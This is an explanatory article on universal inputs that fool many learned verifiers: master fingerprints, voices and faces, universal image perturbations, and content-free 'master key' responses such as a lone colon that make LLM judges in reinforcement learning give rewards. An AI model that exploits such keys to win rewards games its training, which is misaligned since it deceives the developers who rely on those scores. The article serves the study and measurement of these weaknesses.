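# Universal inputs that pass many learned verifiers, reward models and classifiers at once

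## What does it mean for one input to pass many learned verifiers?

A learned verifier is a model trained to accept, reject or score an input. Phones use learned verifiers to recognise their owners, photo software uses them to sort pictures, and AI developers use them to mark other models' answers. Testers usually report a verifier's mistakes as an average, such as the share of inputs it accepts among those it should reject. This average doesn't show how the mistakes are distributed. They may be spread over many inputs, or they may be concentrated on a single input that the verifier accepts for a large share of users or questions. Researchers have found such inputs in several fields and call them wolves in biometrics, universal perturbations in image recognition and master keys in the automatic marking of answers.

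### Three learned verifiers

The fingerprint reader on a phone is a familiar verifier. When the owner enrols a finger, the phone stores a numerical description of it, called a template. At each later touch, the phone computes a new description and compares it with the template. According to Apple's *About Touch ID advanced security technology*, the sensor reads small sections of the finger, and the phone keeps a "mathematical representation" of the print, not an image. In many modern matchers, a neural network produces this representation as a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding. The network learns to place embeddings of two scans of one person close together and embeddings of different people's scans far apart. Face matching on phones is clearly learned this way. Apple's *Facial matching security* describes neural networks that the company developed using over a billion images.

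No two scans of a finger are identical, so a matcher cannot require an exact match. It accepts a new scan if its distance from the template is below a threshold. Raising the threshold locks out fewer owners but lets in more strangers. The target is whatever a verifier checks an input against, which for a phone is one enrolled user.

An image classifier computes a score for each of its possible labels and outputs the label with the highest score. It can serve as a verifier if we choose a target label, such as "dog", and say that it accepts a picture when it outputs that label.

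A large language model (LLM) that marks answers is called an LLM judge. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that receives a question, a reference answer and a response, and outputs YES if the response agrees with the reference and NO if it does not. The judge's target is the question together with the reference answer. The wording of the prompt and the model's training determine what passes, without anyone setting a distance or a threshold.

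Developers also train models on such verdicts. In reinforcement learning, a model (the policy) produces outputs, each output gets a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-reward outputs more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a variant called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The policy writes several responses to a prompt, a verifier checks each one against an answer key or a set of software tests, and each response gets a reward of 1 or 0. The verifier may be a hand-written program that compares strings or formulas, or an LLM judge. With an LLM judge, every YES gives a reward of 1, even when the YES is wrong.

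For the many tasks that have no answer key, developers have relied on scalar reward models, which learn from human preference data to score each response (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026, *Reasoning over mathematical objects*). More generally, a reward model is any model that scores a response to a prompt and whose score is used to train a policy or to select among its outputs. The target is the prompt. A response counts as accepted only if its score passes a chosen threshold. When the score is used only to pick the best of several responses, the threshold is in effect the runner-up's score.

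### Acceptance regions and acceptance rates

One notation covers all these cases. Let t stand for a target and w for an input:

V(t, w) = 1 if the verifier accepts w for t, and V(t, w) = 0 if it rejects w.

The acceptance region of a target t is the set of all inputs w for which V(t, w) = 1. *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs* (Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar, 2020) defines it for systems in which each user has a separate classifier and every input is a vector of features scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The paper gives a toy example with one feature, where all of the owner's samples lie below 0.5 and all samples from other people lie above it. A classifier with its boundary at 0.5 makes no mistakes on these samples, but it accepts every number below 0.5, whether or not the owner could ever produce it, so a number drawn at random passes half the time. Test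 samples check an acceptance region only at the points where they fall.

An acceptance region belongs to one target. To study universal inputs one turns the question round, holding the input fixed while the target varies. The acceptance rate of an input is

AR(w) = P over t of V(t, w) = 1,

the probability that the verifier accepts w for a randomly drawn target. Une, Otsuka and Imai (2007), in *Wolf Attack Probability*, introduced the idea for biometrics, borrowing the word "wolf" from speaker recognition, where it meant a voice that matches many other people's. They widened it to include inputs that no human body produces, such as artefacts and synthetic images. Inuma, Otsuka and Imai (2009), in *Theoretical framework for constructing matching algorithms in biometric authentication systems*, restated the definitions in the form that is most useful here. A wolf is an input whose acceptance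 rate exceeds the average acceptance rate of the users' own samples. A p-wolf is a wolf with AR(w) = p, and a universal wolf has AR(w) = 1: it passes for everybody.

Two refinements matter in practice. Scans of the same finger vary from touch to touch, and a judge may give different verdicts on the same response, so V can be random; AR(w) then averages over that randomness as well as over targets. The other refinement concerns inputs that are right for some target. If w comes from one of n enrolled users, one of the n targets is that person's own account, where acceptance is correct. Inuma and colleagues separate the two parts:

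AR(w) = (1/n)(1 − FRR(w)) + (1 − 1/n) FAR(w),

where FRR(w) is the rate at which the system wrongly rejects w on the user's own account and FAR(w) the rate at which it wrongly accepts w on the others. With 10,000 users the correct part adds at most 0.0001. For an input that belongs to nobody the correct part disappears, and the whole acceptance rate is error. Judges of answers call for the same care. The response "4" is right for some arithmetic questions, so its acceptance rate mixes correct and false verdicts, whereas a lone colon answers practically nothing and owes its whole rate to mistakes.

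The average false positive rate, which biometrics calls the false match rate or false acceptance rate, lets both the target and the input vary:

FPR = P over pairs (t, w) of V(t, w) = 1, counting only pairs in which w is wrong for t.

A verifier's false acceptance rate depends on the distribution that supplies the inputs. Phone makers publish figures that assume the inputs come from ordinary people. Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone's device with Touch ID at less than 1 in 50,000. The chance rises to as much as 1 in 10,000 when the owner enrols five fingers, as one would expect if the phone then accepts any input that falls in one of five acceptance regions. Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* sets the same limit of 1 in 50,000, defines the rate over randomly chosen incorrect inputs, and warns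 that the rate alone is not enough to judge how well a system resists targeted attacks.

For such attacks Une and colleagues proposed the wolf attack probability:

WAP = max over w of AR(w).

It describes the best single input available to an attacker who knows the matching algorithm completely and knows nothing about the victim's finger. Inuma and colleagues call a system δ-secure against wolves if its WAP is below δ. A maximum is never smaller than an average, so the false positive rate cannot exceed the WAP. Nothing limits the gap in the other direction. (Soundness error, a stricter measure from the theory of proofs, lets the attacker choose the worst input separately for each target.)

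### A worked example

Suppose five users, t1 to t5, have each enrolled a finger. The system then receives six inputs. Five of them, w1 to w5, are the fingers of five strangers, and w6 is a synthetic pattern. In this invented table, a 1 marks an acceptance, and every 1 is an error because none of the inputs comes from an enrolled user.

| Input | t1 | t2 | t3 | t4 | t5 | AR(w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
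| w1 (stranger) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| w2 (stranger) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| w3 (stranger) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| w4 (stranger) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| w5 (stranger) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| w6 (synthetic) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

Each row gives the acceptance rate of one input, and each column shows which of the six inputs fall inside one user's acceptance region. Only one of the 25 pairs involving strangers is accepted, so a tester who tries only real fingers will report a false positive rate of 4%. The synthetic pattern passes for four of the five users, so if these six were the only possible inputs, the WAP would be 0.8, twenty times the reported rate.

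Testing the synthetic pattern along with the fingers might not expose the problem. If the pattern made up one in every thousand test inputs, the average would rise from 4% to about 4.1%.

The arrangement of the errors matters as much as their number. If the same five acceptances were spread over five different rows, the average across all 30 pairs would stay at 5 in 30, but the WAP would fall from 0.8 to 0.2. Gupta and Joshi make a related distinction between random and systematic errors. An error is random if, once we know whether the response is correct, it doesn't depend on the question or the response. It is systematic if some feature of the response, such as a certain word or layout, makes the error more likely. A universal input causes an extreme form of systematic error, because the input alone is enough to predict the verdict.

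The synthetic pattern fails for t3, but the stranger's finger w2 passes, so together the two inputs pass for all five users. The coverage of a small fixed set of inputs is the share of targets for which at least one of them passes, here 100%. Une and colleagues proved that full coverage takes at least 1/WAP inputs, since no input passes for more than a share WAP of the targets. In the table, 1/0.8 is 1.25, so one input is too few, and two are enough. By the same argument, k inputs cover at most k × WAP of the targets. This matters when attempts are limited. An Apple device asks for the passcode after five failed matches, so with a WAP of 1%, five inputs tried once each could open at most 5% of phones. With a WAP of 20%, the bound no longer rules out opening every phone.

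### How far the maximum can exceed the average

Une and colleagues calculated how much more likely a specially constructed input is to pass than a random one, using a simple fingerprint matcher that compares minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits. The matcher allows 400 possible positions and four ridge directions. Each template has 40 minutiae, and an input passes if it matches at least 25 of them in both position and direction. A random input with 40 minutiae passes with a probability of about 2^−111. An input with a minutia at all 400 positions passes with a probability of about 2^−21, or one in two million, because its positions always match and only the directions are left to chance. If the matcher requires 10 matches instead of 25, the input with 400 minutiae passes more than half the time.

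No real finger looks like that, and checking the number of minutiae would detect it. The maximum therefore depends on which inputs the search allows, so a wolf attack probability (WAP) means little unless that set is stated.

Une and colleagues found a universal wolf for a finger-vein matcher. The matcher labels each of 4,800 pixels as vein, background or ambiguous. It counts the pixels where one image has vein and the other has background, divides by the total number of vein pixels in the two images, and accepts if the ratio is small. An image that is ambiguous at every pixel has no such mismatches with any template, so its ratio is always zero and it passes for every user at every threshold. The proof applies only to the comparison step. Une and colleagues had not found a universal wolf for the complete system, which first extracts the vein pattern from an infrared picture.

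Both matchers follow hand-written rules, so we could work out by hand how often their worst inputs pass. We can't do this for a neural network, and there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. A search can therefore show only that the WAP is at least as high as the best acceptance rate found so far. For example, Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested several judges with ten master keys, which are responses without content, such as a lone punctuation mark or the word "Solution". On one set of questions from many subjects, the most successful key against the open model LLaMA3-70B was a comma, which passed for 79.7% of the questions. The judge's WAP on those questions is therefore at least about 0.8. The paper reports these numbers as false positive rates. Each is the acceptance rate AR(w) of a single input, since the response is fixed and only the question varies, so these numbers aren't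 comparable with a judge's average false positive rate on ordinary wrong answers.

### What "universal" can mean

Inputs earn the name universal for different reasons, depending on what varies while the input stays the same.

For wolves and master keys the target varies: one fingerprint for many users, one response for many questions. AR(w) measures universality across targets directly.

In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for one small pattern of pixel changes that alters an image classifier's label on most pictures it is added to. Earlier work had computed a new pattern for each picture. Theirs is universal across data because the same pattern also works on pictures that were not used to compute it.

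The verifier can vary too. An input transfers if it was developed against one model and also succeeds against another. An input that is universal across targets may not transfer. In tests by Zhao, Liu and colleagues, a lone colon passed for 77.2% of the multi-subject questions when LLaMA3-70B was the judge, but for 4.7% of the same questions when GPT-4o was. A change computed for a single picture may also transfer without being universal, fooling several networks on that picture but having no effect on the next one.

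An input can also be universal in more than one of these ways. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call their perturbations "doubly universal" because they work across both pictures and networks. A pattern computed for the network VGG-19 changed the labels that each of five other networks gave to more than half the pictures. If V_m is the verdict of model m, the most demanding version of universality requires that V_m(t, w) = 1 with high probability when both the model and the target are random.

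The phrase "passes many verifiers" is ambiguous because the verifiers may or may not share a trained model. A million phones of one make may run the same matching network, each with a different template. An input that unlocks most of them has fooled only one trained model, and its success is no evidence about another manufacturer's network. In the systems that Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar studied, each user has a separately trained classifier, so attacking another user means attacking another model.

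Universal inputs differ in form as well. A synthetic fingerprint or a lone colon is the whole of what the verifier receives. A universal adversarial perturbation is only a change, and it needs a picture to act on. If k(x) is the label that a classifier gives to picture x, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues require of the perturbation v that

‖v‖ ≤ ξ, and P over x of k(x + v) ≠ k(x) is at least 1 − δ.

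The first condition keeps the size of the change below a limit ξ, so people hardly notice it. The second sets the fooling rate, the share of pictures whose label changes. Pictures play the role of targets in AR(w), and success means the classifier stops accepting a picture under its former label and accepts it under another. The fooling rate counts any change of label, so a picture that the classifier had already mislabelled counts as fooled if its label changes.

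LLM judges are vulnerable both to strings that stand alone as the entire response and to tokens that an attacker appends to an answer, and Gupta and Joshi's survey covers both. The two attacks need different baselines. If the entire response is a colon, the whole acceptance rate is due to the colon. But a judge might accept a wrong answer even without an appended string, so the string's effect is the increase in the acceptance rate when it is added.

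## How can one fingerprint, voice or face match many people?

Recognition systems make far more mistakes with some people than with others. *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves* (Doddington, Liggett and colleagues, 1998) analysed these differences in an evaluation of voice recognition and named each type of speaker after an animal. Sheep match their own recordings well and other people's badly. Goats are hard to recognise, so systems often wrongly reject them. Lambs are easy to impersonate, and wolves are easily mistaken for other people. Researchers now call these differences the biometric menagerie and also find them in fingerprint and face recognition.

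A wolf is an input that the matcher accepts for many users, and a lamb is a user for whom it accepts many inputs. Lambs alone do not make a universal input possible, because if a matcher made all its mistakes on a few lambs, strangers could open only those few accounts. Since 2017 several groups have searched for real or synthetic samples that match as many people as possible. Each match rate they report is a lower bound on the wolf attack probability of the system they tested.

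### Small sensors and several stored prints

In *MasterPrint* (2017), Roy, Memon and Ross examined fingerprint systems with small sensors, such as those in phones. They used 8,200 partial fingerprints and commercial matching software to look for prints that would work as well for an attacker as guessing the PIN 1234, which according to NYU Tandon's *So You Think You Can Secure Your Mobile Phone With a Fingerprint?* is correct about 4% of the time. They called such prints MasterPrints.

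Small sensors help the attacker in two ways. A sensor that sees only part of a finger records fewer of its distinguishing features, so two different fingers are more likely to look alike. And since nobody touches the sensor in exactly the same place each time, the phone stores several partial prints of each finger and accepts a touch that matches any one of them. If a user enrols n fingers with k partial prints each, every touch gets n × k chances to match. Let f be the false match rate for one comparison. If the comparisons are independent, a stranger's finger passes with probability

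1 − (1 − f)^(n × k).

For one finger with 12 stored prints and a false match rate of 0.1% per comparison, the probability of at least one false match is 1 − 0.999^12, or about 1.2%. With five enrolled fingers, there are 60 comparisons and the probability is 5.8%.

In one of the study's results, quoted in Boing Boing's *Masterprints* (2017), a single MasterPrint matched 1.4% of the partial prints in the collection at a false match rate of 0.1%, which is 14 times the average rate. It matched 10.6% of the people, because each person had 12 prints on file. If the comparisons had been independent, it would have matched 15.6% of them. It matched fewer because the matching prints were concentrated in certain people, who had 1.6 each on average. Some concentration is expected because partial prints of one finger overlap, so the 1.2% calculated for an ordinary finger is probably a little too high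 as well.

### DeepMasterPrints

The synthetic MasterPrints of 2017 were only lists of minutiae, but an attacker needs a picture to make a fake finger. *DeepMasterPrints* (Bontrager, Roy and colleagues, 2017) produced complete images. It used a generator, a neural network that turns 100 numbers into a picture of a partial fingerprint. The generator was trained in competition with a second network, which learned to distinguish the generated pictures from real scans. The method then searched over the 100 numbers for the picture that matched the most people, counting a person as matched if the picture matched any of their 12 stored prints. The search needs only the matcher's decisions, and the generator limits it to pictures that resemble fingerprints.

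Even before any search, the generator's random output produced false matches about twice as often as real prints did. Bontrager and colleagues suggest that the generator reproduces common features more often than they occur in real fingers. The final images had around 20 minutiae each, and matchers processed them as normal prints. Counting minutiae would probably not expose these images, though it would expose the 400-minutiae wolf in the calculation by Une and colleagues.

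Bontrager and colleagues made two versions, one from inked prints rolled on paper and one from scans by a capacitive sensor, the kind that phones use. They ran a separate search for each of three matcher settings and tested the results on 360 people not included in the search. The table compares their results with the rate for an ordinary finger, calculated with the formula above, and with the results they report for the earlier MasterPrints.

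| False match rate per comparison | Ordinary finger (calculated) | One DeepMasterPrint, rolled | One DeepMasterPrint, capacitive | One earlier MasterPrint | Five earlier MasterPrints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.12% | 0.28% | 1.11% | 1.88% | 6.88% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 8.61% | 22.50% | 6.60% | 30.69% |
| 1% | 11.4% | 78.06% | 76.67% | 33.40% | 77.92% |

At the middle setting the capacitive image matched 81 of the 360 people, about 19 times as many as an ordinary finger should. At the strictest setting it matched only four, and the older method did slightly better.

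None of these settings is as strict as a modern phone. Apple puts the chance of a false match with one enrolled finger below 1 in 50,000, or 0.002%. The strictest setting in the table gives an ordinary finger a chance of about 0.12%, sixty times that limit. The experiments also used licensed matching software, not the matchers in phones, so the 22.5% is not an estimate of the share of phones that such an image would open.

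Bontrager and colleagues then tried the two images from the strictest search on two other matchers. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the capacitive image matched 2.78% of people on Bozorth3, a free matcher, and 3.61% on Innovatrics, a commercial one. Each person had 12 stored prints, so an ordinary finger should match about 1.2% of people, and the capacitive image matched only two to three times as many. *DeepMasterPrints* describes the Bozorth3 results as around 30 times better than an average fingerprint, which is roughly 2.78% divided by 0.1%, but 0.1% is the rate for a single comparison. The rolled image matched 23.06% of people on Bozorth3 but 0.83% on Innovatrics, fewer than an ordinary finger should.

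### Voices

Researchers have found the same weakness in voice and face matchers, which don't depend on partial prints, so small sensors cannot be the whole explanation.

In *Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification*, Marras, Korus and colleagues (2022) studied voice matchers that compare embeddings, which a neural network called the speaker encoder computes from recordings. They altered an ordinary recording to raise its average similarity to recordings of 1,000 people, then tested the altered recording, which they call a master voice, on a second group of 1,000. They did this separately for men and women, repeating the search from 100 starting recordings for each sex.

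With the threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate, the master voices matched on average 69% of the women and 38% of the men in the second group, compared with 2.4% and 0.4% for the unaltered recordings. These figures are for one encoder, VGGVox, and the search had full access to it.

The system held ten recordings of each user, which could give an impostor ten chances to match, as with partial fingerprints. Marras and colleagues compared two ways of using the recordings. The first accepts a match with any one of them. With a threshold that gives 1% false alarms per comparison, an ordinary woman's voice passed for 7.3% of women, close to the 9.6% expected from ten independent comparisons. The second averages the ten embeddings into one and sets the threshold for that procedure, which lowered the rate for ordinary voices to 2.4%. The 69% for master voices was measured with this stricter method,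 so they remained highly effective even after averaging had removed most of the extra chances.

The system was not very accurate, wrongly rejecting about 23% of genuine attempts at the same 1% setting. Marras and colleagues do not know why women were so much more exposed than men. Men made up 64% of the speakers in the training data, but the paper cites other research in which such imbalances had little effect on overall error rates.

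Most of the master voices worked only on the encoder they were made for. In a test with a looser threshold, recordings altered to match VGGVox matched 89.6% of women on VGGVox but only 2.7% to 5.5% on three other encoders, hardly more than the unaltered recordings did. The search had added faint noise that happened to affect VGGVox but left the speaker sounding the same. Marras and colleagues got a different result when they searched over the settings of a voice-cloning program, so that the search could change only the kind of voice. On a small set of clean recordings, the cloned voices matched 38.5% of women on VGGVox and 12.9% to 29.9% on the other three encoders, where the starting voices had matched 4.1% to 7.8%. It therefore seems that some voices do resemble many others, and that these are partly the same voices across separately trained encoders. On a larger and noisier collection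 the effect was weaker, and for men on one encoder it reversed.

### Faces

Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf applied the generator-and-search method to faces in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (2021). Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) contains photographs of 5,749 people. They searched for a face that matched as many as possible of 4,038 of these people, then tested it on the other 1,711. The best face matched 21.6% of the test group, or about 369 people, on the Dlib matcher. The figures were 16.6% on FaceNet and 17.6% on SphereFace, both with thresholds set for a false match rate of about 0.1%.

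Even a crude search, which generated faces at random and kept the best one, found a face that matched between 4.7% and 9.9% of the test group, depending on the matcher. You cannot tell from a false match rate of 0.1% that such faces are so easy to find.

To cover more people, Shmelkin and colleagues searched for faces one at a time, each time removing the people whom earlier faces had matched. Nine faces covered 44% of people on FaceNet and SphereFace and 64% on Dlib. These figures are less informative than the single-face figures because the search and the test used the same 5,749 people.

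Shmelkin and colleagues also grouped the Dlib embeddings into nine clusters and found that about 92% of the people were within matching distance of at least one of the nine cluster centres. An attacker who could submit embeddings directly would need only those nine to match all of these people. But when a network turned the centres back into pictures, Dlib recognised only two of the nine as faces, and the best of them matched about 2% of people. An attacker who must submit a picture can therefore use an embedding that matches many people only by finding a picture whose own embedding is close to it.

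### The dispute over newer models

Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues (2021), in *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, asked how much an attacker has to know about the target. They made eight master faces and tried them on five face recognition models and three collections of photographs, counting an attack as successful if the master face matched more often than ordinary strangers did. The five faces found by searching on a single model succeeded in 16 of 36 cases when the target had the same architecture and training data as that model, and in 3 of 72 when both differed. The faces generally kept their effect when printed or shown on a screen.

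Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, objected that earlier studies had used old models and small test sets, and had mostly tested their faces on the models that guided the search. They tested the faces published by Shmelkin's and Nguyen's groups against six models from 2019 to 2021, including ArcFace, on three larger test sets. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the faces matched on average between 0.01% and 0.31% of people. Their similarity scores were distributed almost exactly like those of ordinary strangers. Even on LFW, which both groups had used for much of their searching, the faces matched only 0.01% to 0.07% of people. Evidently, the search had fitted the faces more to particular models than to particular people.

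This is good evidence that the published faces do not transfer to newer models. The newer models may still have master faces of their own. Terhörst and colleagues did not search for any, and they acknowledge that a model may be vulnerable to faces made specifically for it.

### The capacity argument

Terhörst and colleagues also argued from geometry that better models should leave little room for master faces. Face embeddings usually have length 1, so they lie on a sphere in d dimensions, with d often 128 or 512. Two faces match if their embeddings are at most a distance r apart. Now suppose the model separates people perfectly, so that no two people match each other. The argument compares two numbers:

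N(r, d) = the largest number of points on the sphere with every pair more than r apart (the capacity);

M(r, d) = the largest number of such points that all lie within r of one additional point, the master face.

M/N is the largest share of people that one face could match when the sphere is completely full. On a circle, where d is 2, a master face can match at most two people, one on each side. With r = 0.4, that is 12.5% of the people who fit on the circle. On an ordinary sphere, where d is 3, the share falls to 7.5%.

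Terhörst and colleagues solved both problems numerically for 3 to 10 dimensions and fitted curves to the results. The fitted capacity is

N = exp[d(0.993 − 0.436r) + 3.701 − 3.706r],

which grows exponentially with d, while the fitted M grows only with the cube of d. At r = 1.18, which corresponds to a false match rate of 0.1% on the models they tested, and d = 128, the curves give a capacity of about 2 × 10^26 and a maximum coverage of about 70,000. The ratio is then around 3 × 10^−22. An extrapolation from 10 dimensions to 128 cannot be precise, and the paper offers it only as a guide to the order of magnitude.

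The problem is that the ratio is a share of the available places on the sphere, and the human population would fill almost none of them. By the same curves, 70,000 people could sit around one master face without matching each other. All 5,749 people in LFW could fit there, and the model would still separate them perfectly. Ruling out a strong master face therefore requires both perfect separation and embeddings that are spread widely over the sphere, and only experiments can show whether people's embeddings are spread that way.

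People whose embeddings crowd together need not match one another, even if a single face matches them all. Terhörst and colleagues thought they might, so they also doubted the explanation that master faces sit in such crowds. Suppose many people's embeddings each have a cosine similarity of 0.3 to some point c, and the people have nothing else in common. The similarity between any two of them is then 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. At a false match rate of 0.01%, the four open-source models in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik and Hwang, 2026) have match thresholds between 0.23 and 0.29. A face at c would therefore match everyone in the group, yet no two members would match each other. Ordinary tests compare people in pairs, so they would barely detect this mild shared resemblance.

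### Choosing several faces together

Paik and Hwang returned to the question with recent models and a different formulation. An attacker usually gets several attempts, so they looked for a set of faces that works well together. If t is the embedding of a randomly chosen user and Q is the number of attempts, the aim is to choose points z1, …, zQ that maximise

P over t of distance(zi, t) < τ for at least one i,

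where τ is the matching threshold. This is the coverage of the set. Nobody can compute the probability exactly, so Paik and Hwang estimated it as the share of a large sample of faces that lie within τ of at least one chosen point. The task then becomes the maximum coverage problem, a standard problem in optimisation: from many overlapping sets, pick Q whose union is as large as possible.

Finding the best choice is computationally hard, but a greedy rule approximates it by picking the point that covers the most people, then the point that covers the most of those who remain, and so on. For a fixed list of candidates, this rule reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. Shmelkin and colleagues had applied the same rule to pictures. Paik and Hwang applied it to embeddings and then looked for matching pictures. Their method assumes that the attacker can buy access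 to the face-matching service that the target system uses.

They tested three open-source models and Amazon's commercial face-comparison service, and compared their chosen faces with the same number of ordinary faces picked at random. The table shows the share of people matched by at least one of 30 faces at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. From the second collection, CASIA-WebFace, they used one photograph of each of 10,572 people.

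| System | LFW, ordinary faces | LFW, chosen faces | CASIA-WebFace, ordinary faces | CASIA-WebFace, chosen faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElasticFace | 0.050% | 0.211% | 0.062% | 0.285% |
| ArcFace | 0.039% | 0.157% | 0.040% | 0.309% |
| AdaFace | 0.040% | 0.065% | 0.064% | 0.202% |
| Amazon | 0.041% | 0.114% | 0.045% | 0.153% |

Thirty attempts, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a match, should succeed about 0.03% of the time, and ordinary faces did slightly better than that. The chosen faces did better than ordinary ones on every system, but their success rate was still low, ranging from 0.065% to 0.309%. On Amazon's service it was about 0.11% for LFW and 0.15% for CASIA-WebFace.

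Paik and Hwang's largest reported gain, a factor of 9.5, came with five attempts rather than 30. With the ElasticFace model and the LFW dataset, five chosen faces matched 0.076% of the test faces, compared with 0.008% for ordinary faces. LFW has 13,233 photographs, so 0.076% is at most ten of them, and a ratio of such small counts is imprecise.

Small rates matter more when a system compares each visitor with everyone on a list, as some door-entry systems do. If a set of faces covers a share ρ of people, the chance that it matches at least one of N enrolled people is 1 − (1 − ρ)^N. With Amazon's figures for CASIA-WebFace and 1,000 people on the list, a set of 30 ordinary faces would falsely match at least one person about 36% of the time, and the 30 chosen faces would do so about 78% of the time.

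The chosen pictures looked like white men, but they also matched women and people of other ethnicities. A guard comparing the pictures by eye would have immediately rejected many of these pairs. Paik and Hwang attribute the common look to their method of turning embeddings into pictures, which relied on a collection of photographs that probably over-represents white men.

Paik and Hwang also found some transfer when they built faces using only their own model and tried them on the other systems. With 30 attempts at a false match rate of 0.00001, these faces matched 0.18% to 0.32% of people on the three open-source models, which was about as many as the faces made for those models matched, or more. On Amazon's service they matched about 0.06%, only slightly more than ordinary faces. With five attempts the results were weaker, and on LFW most of the systems accepted none of the faces. Some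 master faces therefore work on newer models where the 2020 and 2021 faces failed, though at low rates.

Master faces appear to be weaker against newer models, even when the attacker has full access. At a false match rate of 0.1%, Shmelkin and colleagues found single faces that matched about 17% of people on FaceNet and SphereFace. At the same nominal rate, five of Paik and Hwang's faces together matched between 1.4% and 2.9% of people on the four systems in the table, and at most 2.8% on the model they used to build the faces. The comparison is rough because the studies used different search methods and test photographs, and a better search might find stronger faces. Still, matchers with the same average error rate can differ several-fold in how many people the best known face matches.

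## How can one small change to an image fool a classifier on most images?

A universal adversarial perturbation can make an image classifier fail by adding only a faint pattern to the photograph, whereas a master face has to replace the whole photograph that a matcher receives. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found such a perturbation for each of the six networks they tried in 2016.

A universal perturbation v has size at most ξ and changes the label of at least a fraction 1 − δ of images. Each image is a list of d numbers, one for each of the three colour values of each pixel, and d is about 150,000 in these experiments. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the size of v in two ways. The first is the largest change to any single number, which they limited to 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. The second is the length of v, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which they limited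 to 2,000. An average image has a length of about 50,000.

### Accumulating small corrections

The method builds v from a sample of pictures. It starts with v at zero and takes the pictures one at a time. If adding the current v already changes a picture's label, the method leaves v alone. Otherwise it computes the smallest extra change that would push the picture, with v added, across the decision boundary, the surface between pictures with different labels. It adds that change to v and shrinks the result if it exceeds the size limit. After several passes, v fools the classifier on most of the sample.

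In practice, the corrections for different images add up, although the correction for a dog could have cancelled the one for a teapot, and shrinking the perturbation v could have undone both. They can also add up to many different perturbations. Taking the same images in five different orders gave five perturbations for the network GoogLeNet that looked alike but were almost perpendicular to one another as vectors.

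### Fooling rates within and across networks

The sample consisted of 10,000 pictures from ImageNet, a collection of photographs, with ten from each of its 1,000 classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested each perturbation on 50,000 other ImageNet pictures, both on the network it was made for and on the other five. The table gives the share of pictures whose label changed, with ξ = 10. The columns show the network they used to make the perturbation, and the rows show the network they tested it on.

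| Tested on | Made on VGG-19 | Made on VGG-16 | Made on ResNet-152 | Made on GoogLeNet | Made on CaffeNet | Made on VGG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 73.1% | 45.5% | 39.8% | 39.9% | 42.1% |
| VGG-16 | 73.5% | 78.3% | 47.0% | 39.2% | 39.9% | 42.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 58.0% | 63.4% | 84.0% | 45.5% | 48.0% | 47.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 53.6% | 56.5% | 50.5% | 78.9% | 47.7% | 48.4% |
| CaffeNet | 57.2% | 55.8% | 46.3% | 43.8% | 93.3% | 71.8% |
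| VGG-F | 64.0% | 63.4% | 46.3% | 46.2% | 74.0% | 93.7% |

Each perturbation fooled the network it was computed for on between 77.8% and 93.7% of new pictures, almost the same share as in the sample of 10,000, so its effect extended beyond the sample. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation computed from only 500 pictures fooled the network on more than 30% of the test pictures, although 500 pictures cannot include one from every class.

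The perturbations also worked on networks they were not made for, though less well. The lowest fooling rate in the table is 39.2%, and the lowest for the VGG-19 perturbation is 53.6%. Transfer was strongest between similar designs, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19.

Random noise fools a classifier far less often than a universal perturbation of the same length. At a length of 2,000, the perturbation fooled CaffeNet on 85% of pictures, while a random vector fooled it on 10%.

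Some of these early rates may be hard to reproduce. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) reran the original method for *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*. It fooled GoogLeNet on 55.0% of pictures instead of the published 78.9%, and on 15.9% when the sample had 500 pictures. ResNet-152 fell from 84.0% to 57.4%, while the two VGG networks stayed within about three points of their published rates. Different trained copies of the networks or different settings could explain the gap.

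Better search methods have since made the question less important. Zhang, Xu and colleagues' method fools GoogLeNet, AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 on 92.9% to 98.4% of pictures at the same size limit. Using a sample of only 500 pictures, it still fools them on 83.9% to 96.8%. Transfer between networks has improved too. Their perturbation for ResNet-152 fools VGG-16 on 81.5% of pictures, compared with 47.0% for the one from 2016.

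### Dominant labels

The classifier assigns fooled images to some of the 1,000 labels more often than others. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from one label to another whenever the perturbation moved most images of the first class to the second label. The arrows formed separate groups, and in each group nearly all of them pointed to a single label. The method didn't specify these dominant labels as targets.

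If we treat the classifier as a verifier that checks whether a picture has a dominant label, the perturbation makes it accept pictures of many unrelated classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues hypothesized that dominant labels occupy especially large regions in the space of possible pictures, so perturbing almost any photograph is likely to move it into one of them, but they did not measure the regions.

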